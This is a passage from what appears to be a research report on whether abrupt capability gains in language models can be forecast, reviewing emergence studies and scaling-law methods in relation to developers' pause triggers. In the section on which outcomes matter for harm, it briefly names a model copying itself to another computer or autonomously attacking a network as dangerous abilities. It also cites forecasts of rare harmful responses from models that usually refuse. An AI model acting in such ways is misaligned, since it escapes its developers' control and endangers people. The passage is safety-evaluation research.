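Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this weakness might account for most of the published cases. Their argument is mainly arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Raising accuracy on each step by nine percentage points, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore raises the success rate on the whole task by more than 55 points.

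The same calculation links a jump to a smooth loss curve. If the loss on a step is the negative logarithm of p, the model completes all ten steps with probability e^(−10 × loss). Suppose the loss per step falls to a third of its previous value with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | Loss per step | Success on one step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.90 | 41% | 0.01% |
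| 10× | 0.30 | 74% | 5% |
| 100× | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000× | 0.033 | 97% | 72% |
| 10,000× | 0.011 | 99% | 89% |

The loss falls by the same factor in each row, but someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no ability in the first row and a useful ability by the third. A small test can also miss a low success rate. The smallest model completes about one task in 8,100, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 200 tasks.

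The curve is steep but not vertical. A developer that started at the second row and tested after every fourfold increase in compute, as Anthropic's first policy required, would see scores of about 5%, 21%, 45% and 66%. With these invented constants, all-or-nothing scoring would not by itself stop a pause trigger from working, as long as the developer treated the 5% score as a warning.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for a fully correct answer, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest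 model scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. The jump also looked sudden partly because there were no models to test between the two largest, one of which had 26 times as many weights as the other.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-labelled list for BIG-Bench appeared under one of two measures, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Both give a question either full marks or nothing. This is evidence that the choice of measure matters, because BIG-Bench often applies several measures to the same task. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared.

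Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the choice of measure can create an apparent jump by producing one in image models, where nobody had seen any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

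These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump on its own, but they don't show that it produces every jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper itself says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

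The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets every step right on nine out of ten ten-step tasks and every step wrong on the other. Its success rate is 90% both per step and on whole tasks, but the formula gives 35% for whole tasks. A model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

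Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model itself changes abruptly, whether the useful outcome changes abruptly, and whether anyone could have predicted the change. In the ten-step example, the model improves smoothly but the outcome rises steeply, and a developer who measured single steps could have predicted the rise. The answers differ in other cases.

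### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that would remain under a better measure. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same text, with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese datasets. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were two exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval) and two versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, the models scored at chance and began to improve only after their loss fell to about 2.2.

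Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous measures, including the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the turning point remained. They therefore proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

Their analysis also shows that a model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve just because the model becomes less confident, even if it has learned nothing about the right answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option a probability of one quarter scores half that, 0.75. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could be of this kind, although they used different tasks.

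Du and colleagues found a sudden start followed by a gradual climb, so a developer that tested often would have time to notice it. They did not apply continuous measures to the maths problems, so all-or-nothing scoring may still explain the turning point there. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Another developer would have to find its own turning point, and could not predict it from the flat part of the curve.

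### Abrupt changes inside small models

Researchers have also watched individual models acquire abilities during training. The best-known case is grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 3 − 5 is 95. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the network soon gets all its training examples right, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply on them. It has gone from memorising answers to using a general method. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the length of the delay, and whether the change happens at all, depend on the variety of the data and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps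 the weights small.

Grokking shows that a model's score on its training data can give no warning of a coming change. But it happens in networks that have seen the same few examples many times. Du and colleagues point out that large language models usually haven't fitted their training text as closely as those networks have, although they may have done so for particular patterns within it, such as addition.

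Induction heads are closer to what happens in a large model. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model draws on, and an induction head is one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared in the text, the model can complete the name when "Ada" appears again. Learning from examples in a prompt depends partly on this skill.

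*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better a model predicts a random sequence when it is repeated. It used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many snapshots from training. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, repetition lowered the loss by only 0.022. At the next snapshot, after about 2.1 billion, it lowered the loss by 9.7, which means the model gave the correct token a probability about 16,000 times higher on the repeat than the first time. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because loss is a continuous measure. The rise may still have been gradual between these two snapshots, since there are no public ones in between.

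Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of these jumps. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated series of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring snapshots saved during training, at a different point in each run. When they imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot on the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. It had apparently already learned every part of the skill except the right attention patterns.

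This experiment makes it hard to dismiss the change as an effect of scoring. Some doubt remains, because an increase in probability from 0.01% to 1% would greatly reduce loss but be hard to see on a chart of probabilities. The result also suggests how an ability can appear suddenly after slow learning. The model may learn most of the components but be unable to use them until it learns the last one.

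### The same recipe, with different results

For each model size, Baherwani and colleagues compared ten runs that differed in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. Developers normally train only one large model of each size, so they don't see how much the result depends on the seed. To measure this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

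In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs had been rising gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore find either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

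The division remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any one token. This counts against the view that better scoring makes progress smooth. But their results also count against the idea that an ability needs a particular, very large scale. Models could learn the longer sums once they had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which is well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

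Zhao and colleagues then tested real language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Training many from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, 80 times for each mixture of data, and continued training. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models, with half a billion weights, scored close to zero. At 10% their scores split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The larger models, with 1.5 billion weights, consistently reached that level at 10%.

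Much of this jump reflects whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That casts some doubt on MMLU as an example of emergence, because a model may know more than it can express in that format. The division between the runs remains, however, and it also appeared in their loss on MMLU, though not in their ordinary training loss.

Suppose the chance that a training run produces some dangerous ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive scales, and the developer trains one model at each. There is a 25% chance (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4) that the first three models all lack the ability. The fourth would then probably have it, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly even though its probability had risen at every scale. For the same reason, a safe result for one model is weaker evidence than it seems that a second model trained by the same recipe is also safe.

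It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. Larger models usually succeeded more reliably in these experiments, so luck may matter little for abilities well within a large model's reach. It would matter most for abilities at the edge of that reach, which are the ones a pause trigger has to deal with.

### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce a jump through a separate mechanism. The developer typically has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A skill that the model almost never shows can therefore stay rare for a long time, until a few successes make further ones more likely.

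Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced such a jump in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They gave it programming puzzles in an invented language that couldn't have been in its pretraining data. The model solved none of them in 128 tries each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which raised the success rate slightly above zero. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

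The partial credit was essential. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from controlled experiments that pass-or-fail rewards can't take a model beyond the limits of its starting point, but that sufficiently detailed and accurate rewards can teach it to do things it almost never did before.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, asked whether anyone could predict which training runs would jump in ability. Their models played a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. In some cases the key will never work, and the player should switch to another tool after two failures. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could control how often the model had seen a player switch at the right time. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested whether the model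 had learned to switch on nine kinds of obstacle. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of them. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on only some in the other 19.

Whether a single run learned to switch looked like chance, but the odds depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain at least one success with the new behaviour, which could be calculated beforehand. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did.

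The odds of a jump can depend on differences in success rate that an ordinary test would miss. Suppose a model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, and the developer runs 6,400 groups of 16 attempts each. Each group has about a 0.8% chance of containing at least one success (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁶), so the developer can expect about 51 successful groups, and a jump is more likely than not. If the model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, the expected number is about 5 and a jump is unlikely. Both models would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

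More training can also turn a seemingly unreachable skill into a likely one. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the usual amount of reinforcement learning, but 15 out of 20 did with four or eight times as much, which almost exactly matched the prediction from the count. A developer that tests a model, finds no sign of a skill and then scales up post-training could be surprised when the skill appears.

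The models in this study had at most 85 million weights, and the figure of 35 holds only for this game and training method. It is not yet known whether a count like this works for frontier models. If developers knew which behaviour to count, they would at least have something to measure before a training run.

The amount a base model gains from post-training may also change abruptly during pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning applied to snapshots from different stages of pretraining. Early snapshots improved little, and later ones improved when the rewards were correct. Then, partway through pretraining, large gains abruptly appeared even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about the right answers, so these gains presumably came from abilities the model already had. Pretraining can evidently widen the elicitation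 gap quickly.

### Which outcomes matter for harm

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under an all-or-nothing measure but gradual under a finer one. For a pause trigger, the answer depends on how the harm would happen. A model may need to get every step right to copy itself to another computer or attack a network on its own. If so, the all-or-nothing measure matches the danger. An increase in the overall success rate from 35% to 90% is just as dangerous even if the success rate of each step rose by only nine percentage points.

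Other kinds of harm begin earlier than such a score suggests. Someone who already knows how to do two of the ten steps gains a great deal from a model that can do the other eight, even though the model would fail the test. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly. A model that completes an attack 0.1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. If failed attempts take little effort and attract no attention, a score that rounds to zero is weak evidence of safety.

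### Could anyone have foretold it?

A smooth measure can give warning before an all-or-nothing score changes, but forecasters still have to work out what it implies for that score. Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. Later methods try to make this kind of prediction, with some success on particular tasks.

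Howe went further by using a model's internals to forecast an abrupt change. Before an induction head can form, a simpler component usually has to develop that lets each token draw on the one before it. In 30 small models, trained identically except for their seeds, this component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the model learned to copy, which was around 15% of the training up to that point. A forecast based on falling loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed his rule before testing it on new models. It gave a correct range in all 10 cases with a wider network and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

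The signal also produced false alarms. In an artificial language where the simpler component was useful for other reasons, that component appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. He removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behaviour.

So an abrupt change can still be predictable. But Howe studied a single ability in very small models, and he could do it only because earlier research had established how that ability develops. He acknowledges that most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. The lead time might also be short. If the same 15% applied to an ability that appeared at the end of a three-to-four-month training run, the developer would have two to two and a half weeks of warning. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month just to finish testing and decide what to do.

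Forecasters also need to test for the right ability in the right way. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that researchers haven't tested every possible task, so they don't know all the abilities that have already emerged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. This improvement came from prompting rather than from scale, and even a perfect record of the models' earlier scores would not have helped forecasters predict it, because the earlier tests had not used that way of prompting. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

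## Can scores on a given task be forecast from smaller models?

Developers can often forecast a larger model's score on a familiar test to within a few percentage points, sometimes from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts are most accurate when all the models are trained the same way and the small ones already show some sign of the ability being tested. There is little evidence on how well they work for tests of dangerous abilities.

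### From compute to loss to score

A common method is to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, then convert that loss into a task score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* on two open models from the OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained 16 much smaller models, combining four sizes with four amounts of data per size, using less than 1% of the two targets' compute in total. The largest of the 16 used about 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as many.

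The loss in the first step is a task loss, meaning the model's error in predicting the text of the correct answers to the test questions. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it with the formula

**L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E**

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the small models. For the second step, they plotted accuracy against task loss for about 1,400 snapshots saved during training, and drew an S-shaped curve through the points. Weak models have a high loss and score no better than guessing, strong models have a low loss and score near 100%, and the curve rises steeply in between.

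The forecasts were off by about 4 percentage points on average across eight tests, and by less than 2 points on four of them, including the MMLU exam. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from model size and training data, the average error was more than 30 points. Meta had earlier used the same kind of S-shaped curve for its Llama 3 models, but Bhagia and colleagues report that Meta forecast scores on only one test, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge.

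Their own forecasts were also least accurate on ARC-Challenge, falling about 17% below the actual scores for both targets. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind for a pause trigger. Using the loss on general web text in the middle step cut this error to 1.4% for the smaller target, but it raised the error on MMLU for the larger target from 0.7% to 5%. No single choice was best for every test, and a developer has to choose before the large model exists.

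Forecasts tended to be worst on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated between snapshots (the correlation was 0.82). A developer can partly remedy this by measuring that noise in advance and putting less trust in the forecasts it affects.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in score

The steepness of the S-shaped curve determines how much a small error in the first step matters. A simple version of the curve is

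**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (L₀ − L)))**

where L₀ is the loss at which the model scores 50% and k sets the steepness. Suppose k is 50 per unit of loss, and the developer forecasts a loss of exactly L₀ and therefore a score of 50%. If the actual loss turns out 0.02 lower, k × (L₀ − L) equals 1 and the score is 73%. If the loss is 0.02 higher, the score is 27%.

The same error spans fewer percentage points near the bottom of the curve, where the actual score could be 0.7% or 5% when the forecast is 2%. But the higher score is about seven times the lower one, which matters if an attacker can try repeatedly.

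An error of 0.02 can also use up much of a safety buffer. Under the invented scaling law used earlier for pretraining loss, which has a floor of 0.50, a model with a loss near 0.83 needs about 1.9 times as much compute to improve by 0.02. A fourfold gap between tests reduced Anthropic's original sixfold buffer to a factor of only 1.5. If task loss followed that law, an error of 0.02 would be larger than the remaining buffer.

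### Abilities that small models barely show

If every small model scores zero, many S-shaped curves fit the data equally well but give very different predictions for larger models. In one case, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest models of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-weight model would score close to 100% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. Researchers have tried several ways to get useful information from models that appear to fail completely.

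In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model attempt each problem until it succeeded once or twice, or reached a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. They then divided the successes by the attempts, which let them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

They then assumed that a model with N weights has a success rate of P = e^(−c × N^(−α)), so the negative logarithm of P shrinks by the same factor each time the model doubles in size. Suppose that factor is 0.75 and a small model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model twice as large would succeed once in 1,000, the next once in about 180, and the one after that once in about 50. On an ordinary test with 100 questions, the models would probably get no answers right until the last two doublings.

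Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and forecast the largest in each, with 2.4 billion weights, from models with up to 1.5 billion. They made one forecast from average scores and another by fitting each question separately, with some help from the loss on the correct answers:

| Test | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
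| Programming, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first forecast by question was off by 0.05% of the actual score, but the last was 19% too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so training the target model took about 2.6 times as much compute as training the next largest model.

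The method had more trouble with eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step of a task follows the formula, a task made of many such steps improves more slowly than the formula predicts, so the need to get many steps right can't explain the five fast-rising tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internal ways of solving a problem, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. Their only evidence is that a curve based on this idea fits better.

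Another approach is to give the small models extra training on the task, called fine-tuning, and see whether the ability appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned snapshots of a model with 3 billion weights on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker snapshots began to score above chance. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the pretraining loss at which a model would begin to show the ability without fine-tuning.

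Snell and colleagues checked these forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Using smaller models, they could predict the start of the ability on MMLU at up to 4.3 times those models' compute. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common sense. All four limits are below a sixfold buffer, and three are below the fourfold step that Anthropic allowed between tests. Snell and colleagues contrast them with OpenAI's reported forecasts for GPT-4, which worked a thousandfold ahead in compute but covered abilities that smaller models already had.

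They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the correct loss, which is fairly lenient. For a hard programming test, they separately estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would need a loss 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-weight version, which would take about 325 billion weights. The method predicts when scores will start to rise, but not how fast they will rise afterwards. In safety testing, fine-tuning also helps to measure the elicitation gap.

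Giving small models hints has produced the longest-range forecasts so far of abilities those models barely show. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by degrees. In some experiments they showed the model part of a worked solution, and in others they let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. Scores rose smoothly with both more help and more training compute. They fitted one S-shaped curve to both, in which a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and used it to forecast how a large model would score with no help.

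Researchers used small models from Delphi, a family of open models, to forecast the GSM8K score of a larger one. The small models were trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and the larger one with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, whereas a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%, hints reduced the error to 3 points.

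These results are encouraging, but van Adrichem and colleagues were forecasting the scores of models that already existed, and they chose the form of their curve after studying results that included the larger models. Random variation in training also affected the forecasts a lot. When they used one training run for most of the small models instead of averaging several, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a known correct solution to every problem, which becomes harder to get as tests approach the limits of human ability.

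### Forecasting from other developers' models

A developer may not have to train a series of small models to forecast scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard test results for 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying numbers explained about 97% of the variation in these results, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

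Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves relating these numbers to scores on harder tasks, generally using the 47 weaker models to forecast the 30 stronger ones. They could forecast the rise in scores on several tasks that researchers had called emergent, often from models that scored only slightly above chance, and these forecasts were much better than ones based on compute alone. They also forecast GPT-4's performance on tasks that require many actions in a row. They published their formulas in May 2024, and by September they had found that the forecasts held up well for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

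Publishing the formulas beforehand makes this stronger evidence than a test on old data. But the formulas start from a model's results on standard tests, so they mostly predict how a model with known general ability will do on a harder task. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer also has to predict its general ability, and a new model family may use compute more efficiently than any earlier one.

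### Why some scores resist forecasting

Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives the right answer 6% and the wrong one 8%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

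Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve tests. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the right answer with the wrong options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the link further, and using the Brier score, which can smooth out apparent jumps, did not restore it. They suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, as it would in most dangerous uses.

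Scores on many tasks also show no regular pattern to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular only if scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task with a sharp S-shaped rise therefore counted as irregular, so the 61% figure isn't a failure rate for every forecasting method. Some of the irregularity also came from how the experiments were set up. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading test,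 one study found no trend largely because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer therefore has to check the pattern on its own models and with its own version of the test.

Scores seem easier to forecast when the training data stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier research in which models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss had the same abilities, even if they differed in size, architecture and tokenizer. But developers keep changing their data to improve their models, and each change requires a new series of small models, as it does for forecasting loss.

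Forecasters can also predict scores without choosing a curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that learned to predict open models' later scores from their training histories. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it worked on model families it had not been trained on. Both averages are low, but a low average can still include large errors on the few tasks where scores change abruptly.

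### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

The methods above mostly forecast what pretraining will achieve, so gains from reinforcement learning need separate forecasts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as training proceeds. The developer estimates the curve's ceiling, midpoint and steepness from the early part of the run. With a training recipe designed to be predictable, the extended curves closely matched the final results. The results also showed that a method that looks better than another at small amounts of compute can end up worse at large amounts.

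*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether such forecasts carry over to other subjects. Researchers trained Qwen3 models on maths, or on maths and programming, fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, and compared the curves with results up to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Maths scores consistently followed the forecasts, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. A formula that assumed steady gains with each doubling of compute overestimated scores by a growing margin, because real progress levelled off.

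Some forecasts reach further by using a smoother measure. An agent's average reward per attempt can rise unevenly, which makes it hard to extrapolate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces it with an Elo rating, as used for chess players. This rating rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and allowed forecasts for agents given up to a hundred times more compute. An Elo rating only measures an agent's strength relative to others, so a developer would still need to know what rating corresponds to a dangerous ability.

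None of these curves can be fitted without some early progress. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the success rate jumped only after about 450 steps, so a curve fitted to the first 200 steps would have given little sign of the jump. A forecast made partway through a run also gives the developer no more lead time than the time left in the run.

A developer worried about safety needs to know the best result a model could achieve with post-training, rather than the typical result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an upper boundary from the best results of many differently trained models and examines whether it stays stable over time. If the boundary rises as post-training improves, an old estimate will be too low.

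### Forecasts for AI agents

Many of the abilities that worry developers involve agents, which are models that use software tools and carry out long tasks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of forecasting the scores of leading models, using past results for 38 models on six ordinary tests. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones. The best method predicted a model's general ability from its release date and then converted that into a score, with a typical error of about 8 points. The error was about 10 points for a similar method using Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and about 12 points for predicting scores directly from training compute.

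They chose the Elo method for agents because the data were public, and used it to forecast scores for January 2026. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they forecast 55% with a simple setup and 66% with the best available tools and prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults, they forecast 54% and 87%, respectively.

The gap between the last two figures is larger than the typical forecast error, and a similar gap already existed when they made the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems in their simple setup, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. Even a perfect forecast of the simple-setup score would have understated what the model could do by about 29 percentage points.

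Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. Some of their test periods were only two months long, so the measured errors are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be. They expected agents to match human experts on a test of AI research engineering around December 2026, but with a very wide 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033.

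### Rare behaviour in a finished model

A developer may also need to forecast what an existing model will do once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many requests was to draw out a harmful response, even when the model usually refused, and examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. The negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Hu and colleagues used the same pattern, with model size in place of the number of requests.

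Jones and colleagues mainly tested four of Anthropic's models on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. To make a forecast, they fitted a line to the ten requests most likely to produce the harmful answer and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

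A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when an ordinary test would report zero. It can reduce the part of the elicitation gap that comes from asking too few questions. But Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, and that assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model's refusals. They also forecast only how the same model would behave with more use, so a developer can't use their method to predict what the next model will be able to do.

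### Tests for dangerous abilities

The forecasts for Cybench and for dangerous chemical and biological information come closest to what a pause trigger needs. Most of the other evidence comes from school maths, exams and common-sense questions. van Adrichem and colleagues didn't try hints on safety tests, though they consider it especially worthwhile. To give an agent a hint, a tester could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it.

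*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes forecasting how much a new model would help people do harm, known as its uplift. Measuring uplift directly requires experiments with human volunteers that can take months, while new models appear much faster. The proposal is to use experiments on older models to fit a formula:

**uplift ≈ β₁ × benchmark₁ + β₂ × benchmark₂ + …**

Each β measures how much an improvement on one public benchmark adds to the expected uplift. The developer could then estimate uplift for a new model from its benchmark scores alone. Different harms would need different formulas, because the benchmarks that predict biological risk may not predict hacking ability. The method is an untested first proposal, and it would need enough human experiments on older models to estimate each β.

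Cost is another obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a realistic hacking exercise from the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 100,000 attempts at one exercise, the most Hu and colleagues allowed per problem, would cost at least $300 million. Smaller models would be cheaper, but heavy sampling is better suited to short problems than to long attacks.

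Flaws in a test also carry over to forecasts based on its scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst case. If all the scores are too low, a curve fitted to them will usually forecast a score that is also too low, even if it fits them well.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking such forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that public records seldom link a model's training resources to its abilities, and that benchmarks and testing procedures change over time. Developers have the missing records for their own models. They could publish a forecast of a dangerous-capability score before each large training run and the actual score afterwards. Comparing the two would show how much forecast error their safety buffers need to allow for.

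## How well do trends over time predict when a level of capability will be reached?

Forecasters usually estimate when the best models will reach a level of capability by plotting past scores against release dates and extending the line. Unlike a forecast from smaller models, which applies to one planned training run, this method requires no information about training, so outsiders can use it as well as developers. These trends have been steady enough to be useful several months ahead. They have been less reliable over longer periods, mainly because progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters were still unsure of the new pace in early 2026.

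### How METR measures a time horizon

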